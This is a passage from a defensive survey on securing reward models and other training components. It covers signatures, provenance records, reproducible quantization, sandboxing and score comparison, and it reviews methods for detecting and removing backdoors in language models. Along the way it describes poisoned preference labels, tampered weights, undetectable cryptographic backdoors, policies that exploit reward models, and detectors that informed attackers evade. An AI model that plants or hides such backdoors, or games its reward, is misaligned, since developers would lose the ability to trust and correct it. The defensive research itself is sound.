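A signature also doesn't show where a package came from. Suppose a company keeps a grader in a private registry under the name "contract-grader", and an attacker uploads a package with the same name and a higher version number to a public registry. If the company's installer searches both, it may install the attacker's package. This attack, called *dependency confusion*, worked against Apple, Microsoft and more than 30 other organizations in a 2021 demonstration. It could affect any team that installs environments as Python packages.

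McCann proposes that each registry also sign the packages it distributes, and that users record which registry may supply which package names. The installer would then reject "contract-grader" from the public registry, even if the publisher's signature were valid. None of the eight package systems McCann compared has all the parts needed for this. The usual protection is an installer setting, and the installer gives no warning if that setting is wrong.

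### What provenance attestations add

A signature shows who released a reward model but not how they made it. Provenance attestations record how it was made, and developers can use two frameworks for them from ordinary software. SLSA sets levels of assurance for how software is built, which McCann describes as ranging from a basic record of the build to sealed builds that two people have to review. With in-toto, which covers the whole sequence of steps, the project's owner specifies the steps and who may carry out each one, and each party signs a record of the files they received and produced.

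For a reward model, the steps might be collecting comparisons, training, converting the weights to safetensors and publishing. If the file's hash at the start of conversion differs from its hash at the end of training, somebody changed the weights in between.

*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) lists the claims that a training record should contain. Each record includes the hash of the finished model, so nobody can attach the record to a different model. The table applies some of these claims to a reward model.

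| Claim in the record | Example | Tampering that a mismatch could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Versions and hashes of the data | The file of human comparisons | Someone changed the labels before training |
| Version of the training code and libraries | The library that trains the reward model | A modified library reversed some labels while it ran |
| Hash of the container image | The software environment on the training machine | Someone replaced the image |
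| Hashes of the output | The finished weights | Someone altered the weights after training |

The modified library is the attack that Entezami and Naseh tested. The library's hash would differ from that of the official release.

Records are also useful after someone discovers a problem. If researchers find poisoned labels in a public comparison dataset, the records show which reward models were trained on it. Without them, developers have to rely on what publishers remember or choose to disclose.

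#### Records that the machine's owner can't easily fake

Somebody has to write the record, and a dishonest cloud provider could train on one dataset and name another. *Atlas*, a framework described by Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller (2025), in *Atlas*, uses special hardware to prevent this. A *trusted execution environment* is a protected part of a processor that isolates a program even from the machine's owner and can sign a statement of what software it ran. Atlas works like this:

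1. Before a stage such as training begins, Atlas hashes the data, the starting model and other inputs, and checks them against known good values.
2. The stage runs inside the trusted execution environment.
3. Atlas hashes the output and signs a record of the inputs, the operations and the machine's software, using a key created inside the protected environment.
4. The record includes the hashes of the records for its inputs, which forms a chain that an auditor can follow back to the original data.
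5. A public log, built on Sigstore's Rekor, stores the record.

Spoczynski and colleagues tested Atlas on the fine-tuning of BERT, a small language model, and on a reranker, the kind of model Tong and colleagues tampered with. Training took less than 8% longer with Atlas.

The results are preliminary, and Atlas's hardware protection centers on the main processor, while developers train large reward models mainly on graphics processors. Spoczynski and colleagues say that supporting graphics processors is still difficult. Spoczynski and Melara also leave hardware attestation to future hardware in their later hashing framework.

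#### Deciding what to let in

Signatures and attestations protect a developer only if something checks them. Tan and colleagues propose a gate that every artifact must pass before a company uses it for training or deployment. The gate checks the file format, verifies any signatures and attestations, and scans the files. It can also use results from running the artifact in a sandbox. It then allows, blocks or quarantines the artifact.

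In one example, a team downloads a model from a public hub. The model has no identified signer and is in a format that can run code during loading. The gate quarantines it and lists what is missing, so that somebody can convert the file or obtain a signature. If a sandbox run shows unexpected network connections, the gate blocks the model.

This position paper includes a plan for testing but has no results yet. The main uncertainty is how much work quarantine would create. If few downloaded models have attestations, a strict gate would send most of them to a person for review, and busy reviewers may start approving exceptions. Tan and colleagues plan to count both exceptions and false alarms. The burden should be manageable for a team that downloads only two or three reward models a year.

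### Re-deriving a quantized model

Many people run a quantized copy of a model that a volunteer made, so the original maker's signature doesn't match the file on their machine. The volunteer could sign the copy, but that would prove only that the file came from the volunteer, not that it is a faithful conversion of the original. A dishonest volunteer could alter the weights during conversion and still produce a valid signature.

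To verify that a converted model file came from its stated source, someone has to repeat the conversion and compare the hashes. This approach has worked for ordinary software, where testers have rebuilt over 96% of the packages in one Debian Linux release with identical bytes. Liu and Tsai investigated whether GGUF models can be reproduced the same way.

They took the 200 most downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026 and excluded two that had no GGUF weights. For one file in each of the remaining 198, they looked for four things:

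- The full-precision weights that the publisher started from.
- The name and version of the conversion program.
- The *importance matrix*, if the publisher used one. This contains statistics on which weights matter most, computed by running the model on sample text.
- Details of how and where the publisher built the conversion program.

None of the 198 repositories provided all four, but 148 lacked only the record of the conversion program and its build, which the GGUF format has no place for. Nineteen model cards named the program's version in their text, but none fully described the build.

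#### Why the same conversion gives different bytes

Computers round numbers as they calculate, and some combine a multiplication and an addition into one step with a single rounding. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and calculates 1.25 × 1.25 + 0.003. If it rounds after each operation, it rounds 1.5625 to 1.56, adds 0.003 to get 1.563, and rounds that to 1.56. If it rounds only at the end, it gets 1.5655, which it rounds to 1.57.

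Such a difference can change the scale chosen for a group of weights during quantization, and therefore the numbers stored for that group. Liu and Tsai converted the same model with default settings on two kinds of computer and got different files for three of the four formats they tried.

#### Filling in the missing settings

The missing information was often small. Liu and Tsai chose four Qwen repositories from one publisher, who had disclosed more than most, and tried to reproduce two files from each. Using only what the model cards disclosed, they reproduced one of the eight files exactly. They then supplied two missing settings:

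- Whether the conversion program combined multiplication and addition.
- The precision used for each array of weights. The label "Q4_K_M" suggests one standard recipe, but the publisher had kept some arrays at higher precision.

With both settings, seven of the eight files matched bit for bit on a standard x86 computer, and five matched on one with an Arm processor. The file that never matched came from an older version of the conversion program, whose output also depended on the exact processor used to build it. For the smallest model, Liu and Tsai also tried to reproduce all 23 formats that the publisher offered. They succeeded with all 23 when they had the full recipe, but with none when they had only the format's name.

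The importance matrix was harder to reproduce. Liu and Tsai recomputed one from the same text, and its values typically differed from the published ones by about 0.006%. This was enough to change 141 of the model's 335 arrays after quantization. Publishers therefore need to release the matrix itself and include its hash in the signed record.

#### Why a close match isn't enough

Liu and Tsai measured how much tampering could go undetected if a checker accepted copies that differed slightly from the rebuilt file. A checker who had to tolerate the differences among the computers they tested could miss random changes to about 0.2% of the weights, or some 2 million weights in a model with 1.5 billion parameters. A few well-chosen changes were more dangerous, since in two of three trials, tiny edits changed the model's next word and passed all the statistical checks.

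Checking a random sample doesn't solve the problem either. If a file has N blocks, someone has altered m of them, and the checker rebuilds k blocks chosen at random, the chance of finding at least one altered block is about

P ≈ 1 − (1 − m/N)ᵏ

A model with 7 billion parameters has about 27 million blocks. If 100 are altered, the checker has to rebuild about 810,000 blocks for a 95% chance of finding an altered one. If only one is altered, the checker has to rebuild 95% of the file for the same chance. Authenticating the original weights behind the sampled blocks would normally require downloading all the original weights anyway, so Liu and Tsai favor rebuilding the whole file.

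Under one proposal, volunteers would sign a record of everything that went into a conversion, including the hashes of the original weights and the importance matrix, the recipe, the conversion program's build settings, and the template and tokenizer. Independent groups would repeat the conversion and post the results in a public log, so ordinary users wouldn't have to repeat it themselves. SLSA records can include this information, but SLSA doesn't require it.

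A single build setting also made the files identical on both kinds of computer for all four formats in the main comparison. In a test on one model, the setting changed the model's ability to predict text by 0.06%, too little to distinguish from zero. The proposal to make it the default in llama.cpp, the program that most GGUF publishers use, was still open in September 2026. It seems well worth adopting, since it would let anyone check future conversions with almost no loss of quality.

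### Valid signatures on bad models

Rebuilding a quantized copy proves that the volunteer who made it converted the weights faithfully, but the weights themselves may be malicious, as in the quantization attack by Egashira and colleagues. In that case, the publisher's and volunteer's signatures would still verify, and the rebuilt file would match the volunteer's copy.

Someone can sign a compromised reward model in good faith. For example, they could buy a set of comparisons in which a paid annotator has mislabeled 0.5% of the pairs, train a reward model on it and sign the result. An accurate attestation would identify the dataset but wouldn't show that some of its labels are wrong. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that their gate can't fully detect subtle backdoors, for much the same reason.

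Attackers can also infiltrate a trusted project. McCann cites the 2024 backdoor in xz-utils, a widely used compression tool, as a case where social engineering put users at risk even though the packages were signed. A popular open-source reward model with one overworked maintainer could be vulnerable in the same way.

A signature on a bad model is still useful once someone discovers the fault. If a user finds that a signed reward model favors a particular brand, everyone whose files match the same manifest can tell that their copy does too, and the signature shows which account or key was used to sign it.

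## Isolating a component and testing its behavior

A valid signature offers little protection if the publisher is dishonest or unknown. A developer who still wants to use the component can run it where hostile code has nothing to steal, and can test whether its scores make sense.

### Following one score through an isolated setup

A reward model needs only its own files, a graphics processor and text to score, so an isolated setup withholds hub tokens, cloud credentials, saved copies of the policy and internet access. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang recommend loading models in a sandbox and running them in containers with minimal permissions. Tan and colleagues would also restrict outgoing connections and file access, and keep central logs for investigators to use after an incident.

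Suppose a developer has downloaded a reward model that needs custom loading code. A cautious setup could handle one answer like this:

1. Before training, the developer copies a pinned version of the model to a scoring machine that can communicate only with the trainer.
2. The trainer sends a JSON message with an ID number, a question about a rental contract and the policy's answer.
3. The scoring machine formats the text, runs the model and gets a score of 0.71.
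4. It replies with a JSON message that contains only the ID and the score.
5. A short program on the trainer's side checks that the reply is small, that the ID matches a request, and that the score is a finite number between 0 and 1. If a check fails, the program stops the run.
6. The trainer uses 0.71 as the reward.

If the loading code contains a credential stealer, it will run on the scoring machine but find no credentials. It will have access to every prompt and answer, but it can't send them to anyone outside. It also can't spread to the trainer through its replies, because they are in JSON, whereas VeRL-Omni's image protocol uses pickle.

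A container gives weaker protection than a separate machine because code that escapes the container reaches the host machine, as happened in the Hugging Face intrusion. Some components can't run in complete isolation. A reward function that gets its scores from an outside company needs a connection to that company, though the developer can block all other addresses.

There appear to be no published measurements of how much this kind of isolation slows training. Moving the data should take little time. A thousand answers of 4,000 characters each come to about 4 MB, which a 1-gigabit connection carries in about 0.03 seconds, far less time than an 8-billion-parameter reward model takes to process them. The engineering is probably a bigger obstacle than the slowdown. Tan and colleagues call a robust sandbox "engineering-heavy" and make it an optional part of their design.

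The checks in step 5 don't test whether 0.71 is the right score. If an altered model assigns 0.95 to a bad answer, the reply still passes those checks and the trainer uses it.

The range check limits how large a false score can be. In the formula for the optimal policy, training multiplies the odds of one response over another by e raised to the gap between their scores divided by β. If β is 0.5 and scores must lie between 0 and 1, the largest possible gap multiplies the odds by e², or about 7.4. Without the range check, a false gap of 10 would multiply them by about 485 million. The check offers less protection if the trainer rescales the scores afterwards.

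### Comparing scores with a trusted model

A developer may have a trusted earlier version of the reward model, or one that an unrelated team trained on different data. That model and the one being tested can then rank the same pairs of answers. Rankings are easier to compare than scores because reward models use different scales.

Unaltered models often rank the same pair differently. If two models each rank 85% of pairs correctly and make their mistakes independently, their rankings differ on 2 × 0.85 × 0.15 = 25.5% of pairs. Suppose a test has 10,000 pairs, of which 200 concern one company, and someone has altered one model so that it ranks all 200 wrongly.

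| Pairs | Disagreement between honest models | Disagreement after tampering |
|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 | 25.5% | 26.7% |
| The 200 about the company | 25.5% | 85% |

Developers should break down disagreements by subject, because the overall figure would pass for an ordinary difference between models and hide the abnormal figure for the company. Comparing the model with a trusted earlier version makes tampering easier to detect, because two untampered versions of the same model normally disagree much less than two different models do.

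Entezami and Naseh compared clean and manipulated reward models in this way, using 1,284 texts that included the hate speech they had targeted. The score distributions suggested that the manipulated models were more likely to reward such text. Unlike Entezami and Naseh, a developer with a suspicious download doesn't know which subject to test.

A set of pairs with known answers makes a second model unnecessary. The developer should write the pairs privately, so that the publisher can't prepare a model to pass, and the pairs should cover the subjects the policy will train on. Puri and Prakash's altered reward models scored respectably on a general benchmark but preferred harmful practical advice in most pairs, so a few dozen pairs of sound and harmful advice would have exposed them.

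A component that includes its own code can pass a test and then behave differently on a later date or after a certain number of requests. Mixing known pairs into the requests throughout training guards against this. The risk is lower for fixed weights with a fixed template, which give nearly the same score to the same text every time.

### Why random tests miss rare triggers

If a behavior appears on a fraction p of inputs, the chance that n random tests include at least one such input is

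P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a behavior appears on one input in a million, 10,000 tests have about a 1% chance of triggering it at least once. Raising that chance to 95% takes about 3 million tests. The developer would also have to recognize the faulty score. If two uncompromised models disagree on 25.5% of pairs, a comparison on 3 million pairs produces about 765,000 disagreements, and the rare behavior would account for only about three of them.

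*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim et al., 2022) gives the example of a bank that hires an outside company to train a loan classifier. The bank can measure the classifier's accuracy on held-out data, but these spot checks miss wrong decisions on rare inputs. A deliberately chosen trigger may never occur in ordinary text.

A backdoor that testing misses is less serious in a reward model than in a safety classifier. A reward model's backdoor affects the policy only if the trigger appears during training, and the developer can test the answers that the policy produces there. If 1% of those answers receive a false reward, a random sample of 500 has an over 99% chance of including at least one. If only one in a million does, the policy will probably change very little. With a safety classifier, however, an attacker who knows the trigger can put it in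 a request.

The developer loses this advantage if the prompts also come from a stranger, as they do in a downloaded environment.

### Watching a training run

The policy's answers change as it learns, so a reward model that ranked the early answers well may score later ones inaccurately. A developer can have an independent reward model score a small sample throughout the run without using its scores for training. Suppose both models' scores average 0.50 at the start. After 1,000 updates, the average is 0.75 on the downloaded model used for training but 0.45 on the independent one. Either the downloaded model has a systematic fault or the policy has learned to exploit an unintentional weakness in it. The developer should stop the run in either case. If the two models are the same size, checking 5% of the answers adds about 5% to the compute used for scoring.

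Reviewers can also read the highest-scoring answers, where a harmful bonus is easiest to find. Suppose tampering affects 100 of 100,000 answers and lifts all of them into the top 1,000. A random sample of 50 from all the answers has about a 5% chance of including an affected one, while a random sample of 50 from the top 1,000 has a more than 99% chance. Reviewers should read some of the lowest-scoring answers too, because tampering can also push good answers down. They may still miss subtle faults, such as a slight preference for one brand.

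In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) automate part of this work. They train one model to exploit a reward model's weaknesses and another, the auditor, to detect the exploits from the reward model's internal activity. When the reward model is later used in training, the auditor reduces the reward for answers that look like exploits. An auditor trained on one kind of exploit also helped suppress others. The method targets unintended weaknesses, and a tampered reward model might be harder to audit because the auditor depends on that model's internal activity.

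### Detecting backdoors in language models

Several recent methods search for a backdoor without knowing the trigger. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that relies on the tendency of backdoored models to memorize the examples used to poison them:

1. The scanner gets the model to produce text it has memorized, which often includes the trigger.
2. It picks out strings that might be triggers.
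3. It tests whether each string changes the model's internal activity and makes its output unusually predictable.

Part of a trigger is often enough to activate a backdoor. Microsoft says its scanner works best when the backdoor produces a fixed reply, and recommends using it together with other defenses.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that backdoored models produce the attacker's text with unusually steady confidence. Their method, *ConfGuard*, monitors a running model and raises an alarm when the model chooses more than ten *tokens* (words or pieces of words) in a row with a probability above 99% each.

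Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, searches for a backdoor trigger without running the suspect model. The method compares the suspect model's weights with those of its trusted base model and looks for a token that the changes affect unusually strongly. Since any fine-tuning affects some tokens more than others, Khilar uses about five clean fine-tuned versions of the same base to establish what is normal.

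Khilar also reports detection rates for Microsoft's scanner and for *Watch the Weights* (2025), which monitors prompts using directions found in the weight changes. The table gives the main results, and its last column is a judgment based on how each method works.

| Method | Backdoors detected | False alarms | Usable on a model that returns only a score? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's scanner | 36 of 41 models with a fixed reply | None | No, because it needs generated text |
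| ConfGuard | Nearly 100% of triggered replies in most settings | Negligible in most settings | No, because it needs generated text |
| *Watch the Weights* | 56% to 100% of triggered prompts | At most 1% | Perhaps |
| Khilar's weight comparison | 14 of 14 models | 0 of 6 clean models | Perhaps |

These rates come from different models and backdoors, so they don't show which method is best. Six clean models are also too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. A method that wrongly flagged 30% of clean models would still flag none of the six about 12% of the time.

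Khilar's 14 models each had well under a billion parameters, and methods that inspect weights have often done worse on larger models. Khilar cites a detector that separated poisoned adapters from clean ones perfectly at 1.5 billion parameters but did only slightly better than chance at 7 billion. Khilar's own method also failed against simulated attackers who knew how it worked, and in some of these tests they evaded it with no trade-off.

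A large US government program reached similar conclusions. IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, started TrojAI in 2020 to find hidden backdoors in many kinds of AI model. In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) call searching for the trigger arguably the most successful approach, though it needs much more computing power than reading the weights. They consider finding backdoors in large language models an unsolved problem, because these models have too many possible inputs to search and a trigger can be an abstract idea instead of a phrase.

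#### Whether anyone has tested these methods on reward models

None of the results in the table come from reward models. The closest tests of defenses were on other oversight components. Tong and colleagues tried weight averaging on judges, and Dabholkar and colleagues tried an AI auditor on image-safety classifiers. *SAFER* (2025), which studies the internal features of reward models, observes that most research on poisoned preference data demonstrates the vulnerability without systematically exploring how to detect the poisoning.

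Methods that read weights might work on a reward model, since developers often make one by fine-tuning a public language model. But training a model to give scores may change its weights differently than the fine-tuning in Khilar's tests did, so the clean models used for comparison should probably be reward models too.

A developer can also look for the damage in the policy, which does generate text. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, tested two models that researchers had poisoned through preference training. Their method works like this:

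1. Take a public model believed to be clean and train it to imitate the suspect's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts.
2. Run both models on a broad set of new prompts.
3. Read the prompts on which their internal activity differs most.

The imitation never learns the hidden behavior, because the ordinary prompts don't activate it. For one of the poisoned models, the ten highest-ranked groups of prompts scored 0.80 on a scale where a perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one about 0.02. A reconstruction of the *Sleeper Agents* backdoor scored only 0.34. The test was easier than a real search in one respect, because the 518 groups included a few that the researchers had specified for their similarity to the triggers. The study measures how well the method ranks prompts, so it doesn't give a simple detection or false-alarm rate.

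### Removing a backdoor

The simplest remedy for a suspect reward model is to stop using it. Removing a policy already trained on its scores has greater consequences, since replacing the policy may mean repeating an expensive training run.

The pruning method by Li and colleagues first searches for strings that act like the trigger. It then compares the model's internal activity on harmless prompts, harmful prompts, and harmful prompts with those strings added, and nearly silences the neurons that react to the strings. After pruning, attacks succeeded about 3% of the time on average, compared with 23% to 52% for seven older defenses. One of those defenses, further safety training, worked well on three of the models, but attacks still succeeded more than half the time on the two Llama models.

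A tester applying the method to a reward model would check whether a string raises the scores of bad answers, instead of whether it gets a language model to answer harmful requests.

Finding a trace of a backdoor may not show how to remove it. When Khilar restored the original values of all the weights that had revealed the trigger, the backdoor still worked 97% of the time. *LLM Forensics* (2026) similarly found that internal features that detect a trigger may not control the behavior that follows. Reese and colleagues conclude that nobody can be certain a repaired model is completely clean.

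### Backdoors that testing can't find

Better tests wouldn't reveal some backdoors. Goldwasser and colleagues proved in a 2022 paper that a dishonest developer can add a backdoor to any classifier in such a way that testers can't detect the change by querying it. The backdoor responds only to inputs that carry a valid digital signature, so finding such an input without the secret key would mean forging a signature.

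The proof assumes that secure signatures exist, that testers have realistic limits on their computing power, and that they see only the model's outputs. The first assumption is hard to dispute here, because the signatures that protect model downloads also depend on it. The theorem concerns classifiers, but the idea should also apply to a reward model, whose score is another kind of output.

Access to the weights doesn't always help. The same paper constructs backdoors that stay hidden even from someone who has both the weights and the training data, but only for two simple kinds of network. The proofs assume that certain mathematical problems are hard, such as finding a faint pattern in random data, and they don't cover the large language models that most reward models come from. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) goes further, constructing backdoors that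 even unlimited computing power wouldn't reveal.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves a more encouraging result for backdoors that an attacker installs only through the labels of training data, including poisoned preference comparisons. If training can learn from a set of labeled examples the rule that recognizes triggers, a defender with the weights and an equally large set can learn the rule by running the same training. The attacker therefore can't use this method to install a rule that is too hard for such a defender to learn.

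Kaneko's experiments on four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters fit this. The attacker's and defender's success rates rose together when the secret rule was easy, and neither did better than chance when it was hard. But the defender needs examples of the trigger, which are often the hardest thing to get. The result also doesn't cover someone who writes the backdoor directly into the weights, as the publisher of a reward model could.

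Two of the researchers behind the 2022 theorem later looked for a way to remove backdoors without finding them. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare this to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see. Their starting point is an old method for correcting unreliable programs. Suppose a program adds whole numbers from 0 to 99, starting again at 0 after 99, and someone has altered it to give a wrong answer for 7 + 5. A user can avoid asking that question directly:

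1. Pick a random number, say 38.
2. Ask for 7 + 38, which gives 45, and for 5 − 38, which gives 67.
3. Ask for 45 + 67, which gives 12, the correct answer.
4. Repeat with other random numbers and take the most common result.

The inputs are different each time, so an error planted at 7 + 5 rarely affects the result as long as the program is right on most inputs.

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove that related methods work for some machine learning models, even when the backdoor is undetectable, provided the correct answers roughly follow a simple mathematical rule, such as a linear function, a polynomial or a shallow decision tree. They call this preliminary evidence that such methods could eventually work on real models. Nobody appears to know how to find the right score for an answer about a rental contract by splitting the task into random questions and combining their scores.
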